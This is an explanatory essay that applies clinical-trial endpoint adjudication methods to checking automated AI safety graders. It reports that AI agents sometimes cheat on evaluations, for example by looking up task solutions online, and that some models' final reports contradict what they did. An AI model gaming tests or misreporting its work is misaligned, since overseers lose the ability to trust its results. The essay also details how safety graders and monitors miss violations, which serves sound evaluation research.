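# Checking automated safety graders with the methods of clinical endpoint adjudication

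## Endpoint adjudication and automated safety grading

Endpoint adjudication is how a clinical trial decides whether a patient had an endpoint, which is an outcome the trial counts, such as a stroke, a heart attack or the growth of a tumour. A doctor at the treating hospital first reports the endpoint. In many large trials, a group of outside experts called the endpoint committee then reads the patient's file and decides by written rules whether it occurred. Automated safety grading does a similar job in tests of AI models. A language model or a smaller classifier reads what another model wrote or did and labels it safe or unsafe. In both cases the main result is a count of labels, so wrong labels can make that result inaccurate.

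### One bleed and one transcript

The POINT trial tested whether adding clopidogrel, a drug that reduces clotting, to aspirin protects people who have just had a minor stroke or a temporary blockage of blood flow in the brain. It enrolled 4,881 patients at 269 sites in ten countries. Because clopidogrel can cause bleeding, the main safety endpoint was major haemorrhage. One patient fell and bled in the arm, but under the protocol, bleeding from an injury did not qualify.

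*Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* (Farrant, Easton and colleagues, 2019) describes how the trial handled suspected events. The site investigator, the doctor at the trial hospital who first reports and classifies an event, filled in a form and uploaded a packet containing a checklist, a short narrative, and redacted copies of discharge summaries, consultation notes, scan reports and laboratory values. The trial's software then picked two committee members at random from the relevant specialty, and each classified the event alone. If they disagreed, a third member reviewed it. If the third agreed with neither, the committee's chair decided and entered the result. The adjudicators classified the arm bleed as a major haemorrhage, contrary to the protocol's definition, and the patient was counted among the 33 with major haemorrhages, with 23 on clopidogrel and 10 on placebo.

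MedAgentBench tests AI agents on clinical tasks in an electronic health record. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in runs from this benchmark that had already been verified as correct. In 38 of the altered runs, the agent skips a laboratory check. The raw record is the transcript of the agent's steps, and the only reader is the benchmark's own grader, which accepted all 38. In ordinary use of the benchmark, each of these runs would have been scored as a success, with no second reader or chair to review it.

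*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks under several software set-ups. A rule could score most answers because they were multiple choice. For the remaining fifth, a program removed marks that might identify the model or the set-up, and a language model then labelled the text. The study coded safe answers as 1 and unsafe answers as 0, and used a regression on the 60,112 values to estimate the differences between set-ups. A cruder grader that looked for refusal keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

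### Why trials set up committees

Doctors with similar training at the same hospital can legitimately disagree about whether an event meets a definition, and the disagreement very likely widens when a trial recruits across countries with different customs of care (Seltzer, Turner and colleagues, 2015, *Centralized adjudication of cardiovascular end points in cardiovascular and noncardiovascular pharmacologic trials*). Disagreement also depends on the event. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* gives figures for seven trials, in which committees confirmed between 87.9% and 99.2% of the cardiovascular deaths that sites reported, but only 61.6% to 88.0% of the hospitalisations for heart failure. Sites and committees disagree more about hospitalisations because it takes interpretation to decide whether heart failure was the reason a breathless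 patient was admitted.

Site investigators sometimes have to classify events outside their specialty. In a trial of an arthritis drug, for example, a rheumatologist may have to classify a heart attack. Seltzer and colleagues mention one large trial run by non-cardiologists in which the sites and the committee disagreed on almost half of the decisions about whether a death was cardiovascular. That figure is unpublished and comes from a company that runs such committees, so it warrants some caution.

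Adjudication also matters in open-label trials, where the doctor knows which therapy the patient is getting and may unintentionally let that influence how they interpret an ambiguous event. Trials of cardiac devices usually work this way, and DCRI's *Clinical Endpoint Classification and Adjudication* (2021), the summary of a workshop at the Duke Clinical Research Institute, records an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calling objective adjudication essential in them. A committee does not solve the problem by itself. RECORD, an open-label trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, had one, but FDA officials still declined to rely on the trial's result. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reported that they worried sites might not have passed every event on to the committee. Duke Health reported that a Duke team later searched for events afresh, adjudicated them again and, like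 the original trial, found no meaningful difference between rosiglitazone and its comparators.

### The usual order of work

POINT's procedure is fairly typical, though every step has variants. The procedure begins with referral, when someone flags a possible event. Sites make most referrals, but in the trials pooled in *Cardiovascular safety for once-weekly dulaglutide in type 2 diabetes*, staff also searched the databases for reported symptoms that might indicate an event nobody had flagged. Each referral leads to a case file, which contains the material a reviewer will see, with clues to the treatment removed.

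Two members then usually review the file independently. Seltzer and colleagues prefer this to a meeting, where one dominating personality can sway the decision. Under the protocol of *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, however, the two reviewers discuss the case and seek consensus. The committee described in *Retrospective analysis of arterial occlusive events in the PACE trial* sent most disputed cases to a third reviewer and, if that did not settle them, to a panel meeting. A document called the charter sets the rules for reviewing cases and resolving disagreements before review begins.

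The last step is the locked label, which the statisticians count. The committee can replace a site's diagnosis as well as reject it, as the committee in the ADVANCE diabetes trial did, according to *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process*.

### What an automated grader receives and returns

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes the grader as a model that scores another system's output against written criteria and returns an assessment that people or systems then act on. The grader receives the output and the criteria, sometimes with worked examples or the record of an agent's actions. It is used when scoring requires interpretation, whereas a fixed rule is enough for arithmetic, such as checking whether a drug dose adds up.

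An automated grader's output can be more detailed than the single binary value Gringras's regression needed. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the grader had to return separate labels for task success, policy compliance, safety risk, type of risk, the outcome of any refusal and the cause of any failure, along with its confidence and a rationale.

There is too much of this material for people to read it all. POINT's committee adjudicated 467 events in a trial that ran for nearly eight years. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, produced 21,600 responses. If a careful reading takes three minutes, two independent readings of every response would take 2,160 hours, more than a working year for one person, and the work would have to be repeated for the next model. Two language models did the grading instead, and three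 people checked a sample of 1,000. The volumes in deployment are far larger. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention a single vendor whose software drafts clinical notes for more than a million patient encounters a week.

### How the two fields line up

| Clinical trial | AI safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Site investigator | Automated grader |
| Patient record | Transcript |
| Endpoint | Violation: an output that truly meets the evaluation's definition of unsafe behaviour |
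| Treatment arm | Model or safeguard under comparison |
| Endpoint committee | Human audit panel |

The comparison in the bottom row fits worst. A committee's label normally replaces the site's, so a heart failure hospitalisation that the committee does not confirm is left out of the adjudicated count. An audit panel usually measures the grader's performance but leaves most of its labels unchanged. The people who checked *SciIntBench* labelled fewer than one response in twenty, and the other 20,600 kept the graders' labels.

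Unlike endpoint adjudication, an audit can finish without resolving the disagreements it finds. For *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), two board-certified clinicians scored the same 100 answers that a grader had scored. The grader accepted 14% of them, one clinician 13% and the other 26%. The study concluded that its grader applies the stricter standard, but left the contested answers unresolved. An endpoint committee would have had to decide each contested answer, since each needed a label before anyone could count it.

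Practice also varies between trials. Under the protocol for *The effect of SENATOR*, a trial of software for safer prescribing, a site's firm verdict on a suspected drug reaction stands if a liaison officer and one blinded reviewer agree with it. Seltzer and colleagues also suggest sending a committee a random sample of each site's decisions to find out which sites need closer supervision, which is essentially a grader audit.

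Automated grading differs from a trial in two other ways that matter. A trial has hundreds of site investigators who make different mistakes, and much of the case for a committee is that it makes their judgments consistent. An evaluation typically applies one grader, or a few, to everything, and that grader may make the same mistake every time. Its standard can also change for every case at once. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of note-writing software in which changing only the grader's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

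The other mismatch favours the AI side. Site investigators have met the patient and, as Farrant and colleagues point out, may know of symptoms that never reach the committee. A committee that overrules a site therefore sometimes has less information than the site did. An audit panel, by contrast, can read everything the automated grader read, and more if someone supplies it.

### Who has proposed this already

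Published work already applies some clinical methods to AI evaluation. Gringras explicitly borrows blinding and equivalence testing (a way to show that two arms differ by less than a stated margin) from clinical trials for use in safety evaluation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) borrows the randomised trial itself. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) models its expert panels on the tumour board, the hospital meeting where several specialties discuss a cancer case.

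Abou Mrad and colleagues come closest to endpoint adjudication. They ask for several clinicians who cannot see the grader's score or one another's, a method for resolving disagreements chosen in advance, and human review of a random sample of the outputs that the grader passed. They derive these requirements from measurement theory and the statistics of diagnostic tests, not from the practice of endpoint committees.

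Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's commentary, quotes the FDA as writing that its expectations about independent adjudicators "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". On its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA stresses that the paper is for discussion and is not even draft guidance. Researchers have also used language models in clinical adjudication itself, to classify trial events, as in *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (2025).

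Use of the word "adjudicate" has grown faster than use of the clinical trial methods it refers to. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), clinicians could see an automated scorer's verdicts while adjudicating them. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) is much closer to a trial, because clinicians labelled 50 items from identical packets, with the model's identity and every machine verdict hidden.

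Nobody seems to have proposed the whole endpoint committee process, from referral to locked label, as a template for checking safety graders. The table above is therefore an analogy, and each row needs its own justification.

### Error rates, prevalence and kappa

Take 1,000 transcripts. A human panel finds 20 violations among them, and its labels serve as the reference, though the panel may itself be wrong here and there. A grader labels the same transcripts:

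| | Violation (20) | No violation (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: unsafe | 15 | 10 |
| Grader: safe | 5 | 970 |

Prevalence is the share of transcripts that are true violations, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The false-negative rate is the share of violations that the grader labels safe, here 5 of 20, or 25%. Sensitivity is the share it labels correctly, the other 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that the grader labels unsafe, here 10 of 980, or about 1%, so the specificity is about 99%. Because harmless transcripts far outnumber violations, even this low false-positive rate makes 10 of the grader's 25 alarms false.

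Grader and panel agree on 985 transcripts, or 98.5%. Much of that would happen by luck, since both say "safe" nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected if each side kept its overall proportions but assigned its labels at random:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The panel assigns the label "violation" 2% of the time and the grader 2.5%, so *p*ₑ = 0.02 × 0.025 + 0.98 × 0.975 = 0.956. Kappa is (0.985 − 0.956) / (1 − 0.956), or about 0.66, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

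A grader that labelled every transcript "safe" would agree with the panel on all 980 harmless transcripts and miss all 20 violations. Its overall agreement would be 98%, half a point below the real grader's, and its false-positive rate would be zero. The agreement expected by chance would be 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, which equals its observed agreement, so its kappa would be 0.

Kappa reveals the problem with this grader, but it also changes with prevalence. If the first grader's two error rates stay the same and prevalence rises from 2% to 20%, kappa rises from 0.66 to 0.80, although the grader has not improved. Abou Mrad and colleagues make a related point with two constructed sets of 100 notes. In both, the grader misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms, so agreement is 90%. Sensitivity is 90% when the set contains 50 unsafe notes but 0% when it contains only five, and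 in the second case kappa falls slightly below zero. Readers of a validation report need the counts in the table because a single coefficient cannot replace them.

In practice, graders sometimes do little better than always giving the same answer. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, the grader matched the author's label for the type of risk on 45 of 54 items (83.3%), while always giving the most common label would have scored 81.5%. Kappa was only 0.27, even though the grader's prompt included a description of the expected behaviour. Abou Mrad and colleagues report a starker case from an evaluation of a paediatric decision-support system. The graders agreed with physicians when both used a graded scale of safety, but when asked for a simple pass or fail, they passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that the physicians had rated unsafe.

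## How safety graders are checked now

Researchers usually check an automated grader once. They take a sample of the outputs it has labelled, sometimes only about fifty, and ask one to three people to label them too. They then report the agreement between the grader and the people as a percentage or a kappa, and use the grader to label everything else.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* describes experts who write or annotate reference answers, experts who score the same outputs as the grader, and experts who read a sample of its verdicts afterwards to see whether they look right. The review treats reference answers as the strongest check because they exist independently of the grader. Reading verdicts afterwards involves no item-by-item comparison, so it cannot produce an error rate.

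A small sample may also contain too few violations to show how many the grader misses. If 2% of outputs are violations, 100 randomly chosen outputs contain two on average, and about 13% of such samples contain none (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

### How many studies do even this

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the methods of 14,171 papers from four language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept 3,334 papers on the thirty most common tasks in which a system writes open-ended text, such as dialogue or summaries. Of these, 679 used a language model as a grader, and 254 of the 679 (37.4%) compared it with human judgements. The abstract's figure of under 8% divides the 254 by all 3,334 papers, most of which had no such grader to check. In 2025 alone, 46% of papers used a grader and 16% validated one, which is about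 a third of the papers that used one.

The cost of human labels explains only part of this gap. Another 179 papers used both a grader and a human evaluation but never compared the two, although 76.3% of these papers measured at least one quality with both. The counts are approximate, since researchers who read 90 of the papers agreed with the automated extraction 88.9% of the time on whether a paper contained a validation.

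When papers did compare graders with human ratings, agreement depended on the criterion. In 70 hand-annotated papers, graders' scores correlated moderately with human ratings of overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4. Good agreement on one criterion is therefore weak evidence of agreement on another, which matters for safety graders that return several labels at once.

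Most of those papers have little to do with safety. The healthcare review is closer, and covers 49 studies that used language models as graders. Thirteen of them (26.5%) involved no human evaluator, 21 (42.9%) involved one to four, and only five involved twenty or more. The share with some human involvement, 73.5%, is higher than Yang and colleagues' 37.4% partly because the review counts any involvement, while Yang and colleagues looked for an explicit comparison.

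The review also found that 36 studies did not test for bias, for example by checking whether scores change when the answers appear in a different order. None of the studies in the review tested whether the grader's labels stayed stable over time. Six did not state their experts' qualifications, and 40% did not publish the grader's prompt. The missing prompts are a serious gap because a new instruction alone can change most of a grader's verdicts, as it did in the audit of note-writing software.

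### A larger audit

The audit in *SciIntBench* is much stronger than most. The benchmark puts each research scenario to a model in five versions. Four ask for help with misconduct, in wording that ranges from overt to covert, and the fifth makes a legitimate request. The researchers sampled 200 responses from each version and balanced them across models, scientific fields, types of misconduct and the user's intent. Three people labelled each response independently, using the same rubric as the graders, and the majority label became the reference label. Three responses were failed generations, which left 997.

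The main grader, GPT-5.5, matched the majority on 90.8% of responses, with a kappa of 0.857. A second grader, Claude Opus 4.7, matched it on 91.5% of the 973 responses for which it returned a usable label. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 90.5% to 93.2%, so both graders came close to human levels of agreement. The results for each version are less even:

| Wording of the request | Refusal rate, by main grader | Main grader's agreement with majority | Kappa |
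|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 79.4% | 87.5% | 0.616 |
| Overt | 55.5% | 93.0% | 0.858 |
| Covert | 45.4% | 77.7% | 0.545 |
| Most covert | 28.3% | 96.5% | 0.910 |
| Legitimate | n/a | 99.0% | 0.870 |

The grader and the majority of annotators disagreed on 22.3% of responses to covert requests. The paper doesn't separate the two kinds of error, so readers cannot tell whether the grader mostly missed help with misconduct or saw it where the annotators did not. If every disagreement went the same way, the refusal rate by human labels could be as low as 23% or as high as 68%. Grader error alone could therefore account for the ten-point gap between overt and covert requests. The 51-point gap between the most overt and most covert requests is much less vulnerable to grader error, because the disagreements in those two groups add up to only 16 points.

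The overall kappa also makes the grader look slightly better than it is. Agreement of 90.8% and a kappa of 0.857 imply that chance agreement was about 0.36. With two labels used in similar proportions by both sides, chance agreement cannot fall much below 0.5. The calculation therefore seems to have treated the labels for legitimate requests ("helpful compliance" and "false refusal") as separate categories from those for misconduct. No grader could pick a label from the wrong set, since the type of each request was already known. Merging the two sets into one pair of labels, helping and refusing, would give a kappa of roughly 0.81.

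Adding a second grader would not have revealed the problem with covert requests. The two graders agreed with each other on 92.4% of responses to these requests, but each agreed with the human majority on only about 77%. If the audit sample is typical, both graders gave the opposite label from the human majority on about 19% of these responses. The graders come from different companies, so using another developer's model does not guarantee independent errors.

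The researchers also tested whether each grader favoured models from its own developer. GPT-5.5 labelled 0.98 percentage points more of OpenAI's responses as refusals than Claude did. This difference is small compared with the disagreement on covert requests.

### Practice at testing institutes

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses automated graders to check AI agents' transcripts for cheating, such as looking up a task's solution online. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the system. Three models each receive the transcript, a rubric with examples of what does and does not count as cheating, the agent's original score and information about the intended solution. For each suspected case, a model returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reports detections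 with an average confidence of at least 5 across the models.

According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, staff read the cases that early versions of this system flagged and used them to refine the rubric. They started with over-sensitive graders because a person can discard a false alarm but will probably never see a case that no grader flagged. When the models disagreed, staff looked for an unclear rule and updated it. They also store the human labels so they can revalidate the system later.

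The disagreements helped CAISI improve its definitions. However, agreement on the cases that shaped a rubric tends to overstate how well the rubric works on new ones. An endpoint committee avoids this by fixing its charter before review begins. A grader's developers can get similar protection by testing the finished rubric on new transcripts. CAISI's two descriptions give no agreement or error rate for the final system.

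*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, compared five grader designs on four sets of human-graded answers to measure how much design matters. The safety set contained 596 responses from 24 models to requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Three people scored each response 0 or 1, with 0 for a refusal, and the researchers added the three scores to get a total from 0 to 3.

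The best grader, GPT-4.1 with a single rubric, had an average error of 9.8% of the scale, or about 0.3 of a vote. Prometheus, an older model trained specifically for grading, had an average error of 34.6%. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the rubric in more detail, GPT-4.1's error rose to 43.6%. A validation result therefore applies only to the model and instructions tested, and changing either requires a new check.

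An average error does not separate missed violations from false alarms. The study also compared graders with non-experts, but only on essays and biology answers, with three people for each. It therefore gives no non-expert baseline for safety. The graders it tested are well behind current models. Dev and colleagues recommend replacing or supplementing non-expert graders with automated ones, but also urge benchmark developers to validate graders against domain experts before deployment.

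The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has proposed a statistical model for such comparisons. It treats each score as depending on the grader, human or AI, and on features of the output such as its length. It also gives a margin of uncertainty for agreement figures.

### What a developer publishes

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says the company uses its own models to grade Claude's responses in safety tests, with human review as a further check on accuracy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released that September, gives more detail. A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a new model.

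One test measures how often the model responds harmlessly to a single harmful request. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model), Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, against 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from requests about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. Anthropic calls its grading of this test "deliberately conservative", and the grading flagged many of these responses even though they actively discouraged drug use.

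Strict grading takes more points from a model that often refuses and then adds detail than from one that simply refuses. If some of those responses are acceptable, the grader's error rate differs between the models being compared, which is called differential error. This can distort the comparison, whereas strictness that affected every model equally would lower all the scores but leave the comparison fairly sound. Anthropic's internal policy experts also read transcripts in each area and described how the new model behaved differently from Mythos 5. Their reading helps explain the scores but does not measure how often the grader was wrong.

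Another of the company's graders errs in the opposite direction. It looks for training episodes in which the model's final report contradicts what the model did, and it flags only clear-cut cases. It flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes on a set of tasks shared with earlier models. The true rate is probably higher, since the grader will miss borderline lies. Anthropic gives no error rate for either result, so readers can't tell how far off each one is.

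The same card describes a behavioural audit with about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, in which a separate model scores every transcript on several dozen qualities. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong critique of an earlier card, objects that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. *SciIntBench* gives this worry some support because its two graders shared many errors even though they came from different families.

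### Graders on unfamiliar outputs

A grader validated on one set of outputs may do worse on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how graders perform when the outputs come from a different model, concern a different kind of harm, or result from a different technique for getting past a model's refusals. The study used five such techniques to put 100 HarmBench requests to four models ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

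The StrongREJECT grader first scored every response from 0 to 1, and people labelled only those above 0.5. They used a five-point scale from explicit refusal to full compliance and counted partial compliance or above as harmful. They assessed whether the model had tried to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses. Contractors who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled another 4,272, and a check of 90 of their assignments found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful. The total is 6,642 labels, though one passage in the paper gives 6,442.

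The study then ran four other graders on these responses. The main comparison used 2,746 of the responses, half harmful and half harmless for each pairing of model and technique, so that guessing would score 50%.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| HarmBench's own grader, plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B | 45% accuracy |
| The same grader, plain requests to Gemma-27B | 58% accuracy |
| JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, across techniques | AUROC from 0.48 to 0.64 |
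| Average of all graders, all 100 requests | 57% accuracy in the text, 53% in a caption |
| Average of all graders, the 41 easiest requests | 70% accuracy |

The first two rows differ only in the model that wrote the responses, yet accuracy differs by 13 points. AUROC is the probability that a grader gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. JailJudge's AUROC values are low, which means its scores barely separate harmful responses from harmless ones, so moving its threshold would not help much. Accuracy also varied with the type of harm, so a single average can hide a category in which the grader is close to useless.

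Restricting a benchmark to the 41 easiest requests raises the graders' accuracy, but it also changes what the benchmark measures, because harms that are hard to recognise may drop out. The researchers chose those requests using the graders' accuracy on the same data, so part of the improvement may be luck.

The study also asked whether agreement between graders is a sign that they are right. For each response, let *p* be the share of graders that label it harmful. The agreement score is

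*S* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 1 when the graders are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. With four graders, a three-to-one split gives about 0.19. On several types of request the graders were almost unanimous and still consistently contradicted the human labels. In a related test, the researchers selected responses that three graders had all got wrong and looked at the fourth. One grader's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on these responses. Had its errors been independent of the others', its accuracy would have stayed near 54%. Averaging several graders, as CAISI does, can smooth out occasional mistakes but will not remove errors that they share.

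### The effect on reported success rates

These errors matter because such evaluations usually count a request as successful if the grader flags any response to it. If a grader with a 1% false-positive rate grades 100 harmless responses to one request, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. One technique in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which creates far more opportunities for false alarms.

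*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects each reported success rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision, the share of flagged responses that people confirm as harmful. This correction can reverse the ranking of techniques. With invented figures, for example, a technique with a reported rate of 80% and a precision of 40% drops to 32%, while one with a reported rate of 60% and a precision of 75% drops to 45%. In the study's leading example, the technique with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction. The study plots the corrected rates but does not list their values.

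This correction is crude because it removes false alarms without adding back missed violations, and it treats a request with ten flagged responses the same as a request with one. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses before counting a request as a success. If half of all flags are correct and their errors are independent, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of three flagged responses is harmful.

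The sample contained only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the harmless ones were its false positives. Graders that share its weaknesses will do badly on those responses. The sample also had few plain refusals, which are common in an ordinary evaluation and much easier to label. An accuracy near 50% therefore applies only to flagged responses and is not comparable with the 90.8% in *SciIntBench*. It is still a serious problem for reported success rates, which depend entirely on flagged responses. StrongREJECT's false-negative rate is unknown because nobody labelled the responses it passed.

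A misprint makes it harder to tell how bad the first grader, StrongREJECT, was. The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports fewer responses at higher harm scores. In that case, nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms.

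Some of the apparent errors may reflect different definitions, because a grader built to detect usable instructions will label some responses differently from people who count any attempt to comply. The graders are also older and more specialised than the general-purpose models that now do much of this work. Newer models probably do better on average, but GPT-5.5's drop to 77.7% on covert requests shows that they can also lose accuracy when the material changes.

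### Which trial safeguards graders have

The ratings below rely on the two surveys for the practices those surveys counted. The other ratings rely on a few studies and are less certain.

| Safeguard in trials | In grader validation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | Common | Graders normally work from a rubric or prompt, though 40% of the healthcare studies did not publish theirs |
| Comparison with expert or human labels | Common, but far from universal | 37.4% of the papers with graders that Yang and colleagues examined |
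| Several independent reviewers per case | Rare | *SciIntBench* used three; 34 of the 49 healthcare studies had four evaluators or fewer in total |
| A rule for settling disagreements | Rare | *SciIntBench* took the majority label |
| Reviewers blind to the model and the grader's label | Rare | *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* hid both |
| A search for events nobody reported | Rare | *SciIntBench* sampled without regard to the grader's label; *A Coin Flip for Safety* reviewed only flagged responses |
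| Reviewed label replaces the first one in the count | Rare | CAISI suggests discarding runs in which a person confirms cheating |
| Repeat checks for drift over time | Absent from the healthcare studies | None of the 49 tested it; CAISI stores human labels for later validation |

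## Defining the event and assembling the case file

Most automated graders work from written criteria, but an endpoint committee's charter also sets out who reviews the cases, what they see and what they do when something is missing. Seltzer, Heise and colleagues (2017) list a charter's usual contents in *Use of endpoint adjudication to improve the quality and validity*.

### What a charter contains

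The charter begins with the event definitions. The committee, the sponsor and the site investigators agree on these before the trial starts. They normally take the definitions from a professional society or an earlier trial, and justify any departure.

It then lists the minimum documents for each endpoint, specifying, for example, whether reviewers need hospital records or only the trial's own report form, and a scan or only the written report on it. In the trials pooled in *Cardiovascular safety with linagliptin in patients with type 2 diabetes mellitus*, each file held a patient profile, medical records and all available laboratory and specialist tests. Original records matter because forms can be wrong. In a check of 701 patients with implanted defibrillators, described by Seltzer and colleagues, registry entries suggested that 62 had received the device outside the guidelines, but the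 full medical charts showed that the number was 22.

Reviewers need expertise in the disease and, in an international trial, some knowledge of medical practice in each region. Few people have both, so Seltzer and colleagues advise considering the committee's combined skills. Training often includes practice cases. In *CHARITY*, a trial of a heart drug, reviewers went over the definitions and classified test cases at a preliminary meeting. Rooney (2020), in *Clinical Adjudication Committees*, recommends using such cases to test the definitions too, because reviewers who disagree may need clearer wording or different documents. The FDA's *Clinical Trial Imaging Endpoint Process Standards Guidance for Industry* (2018) describes mixing test images with the trial's own so that the sponsor can retrain or replace a reader whose performance declines.

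The charter also specifies how to assign cases to reviewers. POINT's software assigned cases at random. The FDA suggests considering a limit on the number of images per session, because tired readers make more mistakes.

Reviewers record their decisions and their reasons. Seltzer and colleagues want the minutes to keep each member's original vote and reasons, even after the committee settles a disagreement. The FDA likewise wants sponsors to lock the original reading for comparison with any later one.

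Amendments are easiest early on. A committee that reviews cases throughout the trial may find that it needs another document while the sites can still supply it. Changing a definition is more serious because earlier cases were labeled under the old one, and the committee would have to review them again to keep the count consistent.

Many trials do not show whether they met these standards. Rooney cites a 2009 analysis of 314 randomised trials in which only a third reported their adjudication methods.

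### How a definition becomes a checklist

Unstable angina is chest pain caused by reduced blood flow to the heart, without a heart attack. A doctor can diagnose it on a general impression of the patient. Hicks, Mahaffey and colleagues (2018), in *2017 Cardiovascular and Stroke Endpoint Definitions for Clinical Trials*, break a hospitalisation for unstable angina into five criteria:

1. The symptoms have the right character and last long enough.
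2. They began close enough to the admission.
3. The hospital stay was long enough.
4. At least one finding supports the diagnosis: changes on a resting electrocardiogram, an abnormal stress test, a new or worsening narrowing or a clot on an angiogram, or the need for a procedure to restore flow through the artery thought responsible.
5. Blood markers of heart damage are negative, and nothing else indicates a heart attack.

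With a checklist, two reviewers who disagree can find which criterion they disagree on. The checklist also prevents some disagreements. For example, it specifies that stronger medication can support the diagnosis but is not enough to establish it. Reviewers must still use some judgement to decide whether a narrowed artery caused the symptoms.

The fifth criterion makes the count depend on the blood test. Tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, have become more sensitive, so many events that doctors once called unstable angina now count as heart attacks. Both conditions are types of acute coronary syndrome, and unstable angina's share of hospitalisations for that syndrome fell from 43% in 2004 to 28% in 2010. Part of that fall probably came from better tests rather than from a change in the patients.

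A checklist also needs a rule for missing documents. Hicks and colleagues note that a committee could still classify an event as a heart attack without blood results if the patient had prolonged chest pain and an angiogram showed a clot. They advise committees to decide beforehand how to handle files too thin for a reliable decision. If the file records only that the patient died, a common approach is to count the death as cardiovascular. Leaving many deaths as "undetermined" can hide a real difference between treatments.

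When a case file is incomplete, Seltzer and colleagues generally prefer a yes or no decision to "unable to adjudicate" or an automatic "no event". They also want the committee to track these cases so that it treats similar gaps in the same way. However, adjudication adds little if too much information is missing.

### The same items for a grader

An evaluation could fix the equivalent items for its grader before it begins:

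| Charter item | Equivalent for an automated grader |
|---|---|
| Event definition | The rubric and label set, including a rule for partial compliance |
| Required documents | The part of the transcript shown, such as the final answer alone or the request, instructions and tool records too |
| Reviewers and training | The exact model version and settings, with results on test cases |
| Case assignment | Which grader labels which outputs, and whether it sees them singly or in batches |
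| Recorded reasons | The full prompt and the grader's complete reply |
| Missing documents | A rule for empty or cut-off outputs and for replies that software cannot parse |
| Amendments | A version number, a date and a rule for regrading earlier outputs |

*Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* tested models' answers to questions about health records. Its grader's prompt asked for a true-or-false verdict, a type of error and a confidence score. A pilot had used four labels, but the scoring counted every "partial" answer as wrong, so the study switched to two. The study then tested the grader on five invented cases, and it got all five right. This test can show that the instructions work, but five cases are too few to show how often the grader makes mistakes.

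A product name may not identify the grader precisely enough, because a developer can update the model behind it. A dated identifier is safer. The same study gives one for a model it tested, gpt-5.4-2026-03-05.

Unusable grader replies also need a rule. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to sort nearly 2.5 million responses into six labels, including compliance, refusal and "safe help", which means limited assistance where full compliance would be unsafe. After a second round of grading for disputed cases, 10,942 responses still had an invalid label. That is less than half a percent of the total, but more than the 7,795 responses that received the rarest valid label. Counting invalid replies as safe would lower the reported violation rate, while dropping them could distort a comparison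 between models if they were more common for one model than another.

The study also excluded empty responses that a provider's filter had blocked. This makes sense when studying how the model behaves, but in a test of the whole product, a block might reasonably count as a refusal.

### Why a new prompt amounts to a new committee

If a trial replaced its committee with a stricter one halfway through, the total event count would change, but randomisation would offer some protection because patients on both treatments would have events before and after the switch. AI developers, however, usually test models one after another. If the grader changes between tests, different graders score the old and new models, so a difference between the graders looks like a difference between the models.

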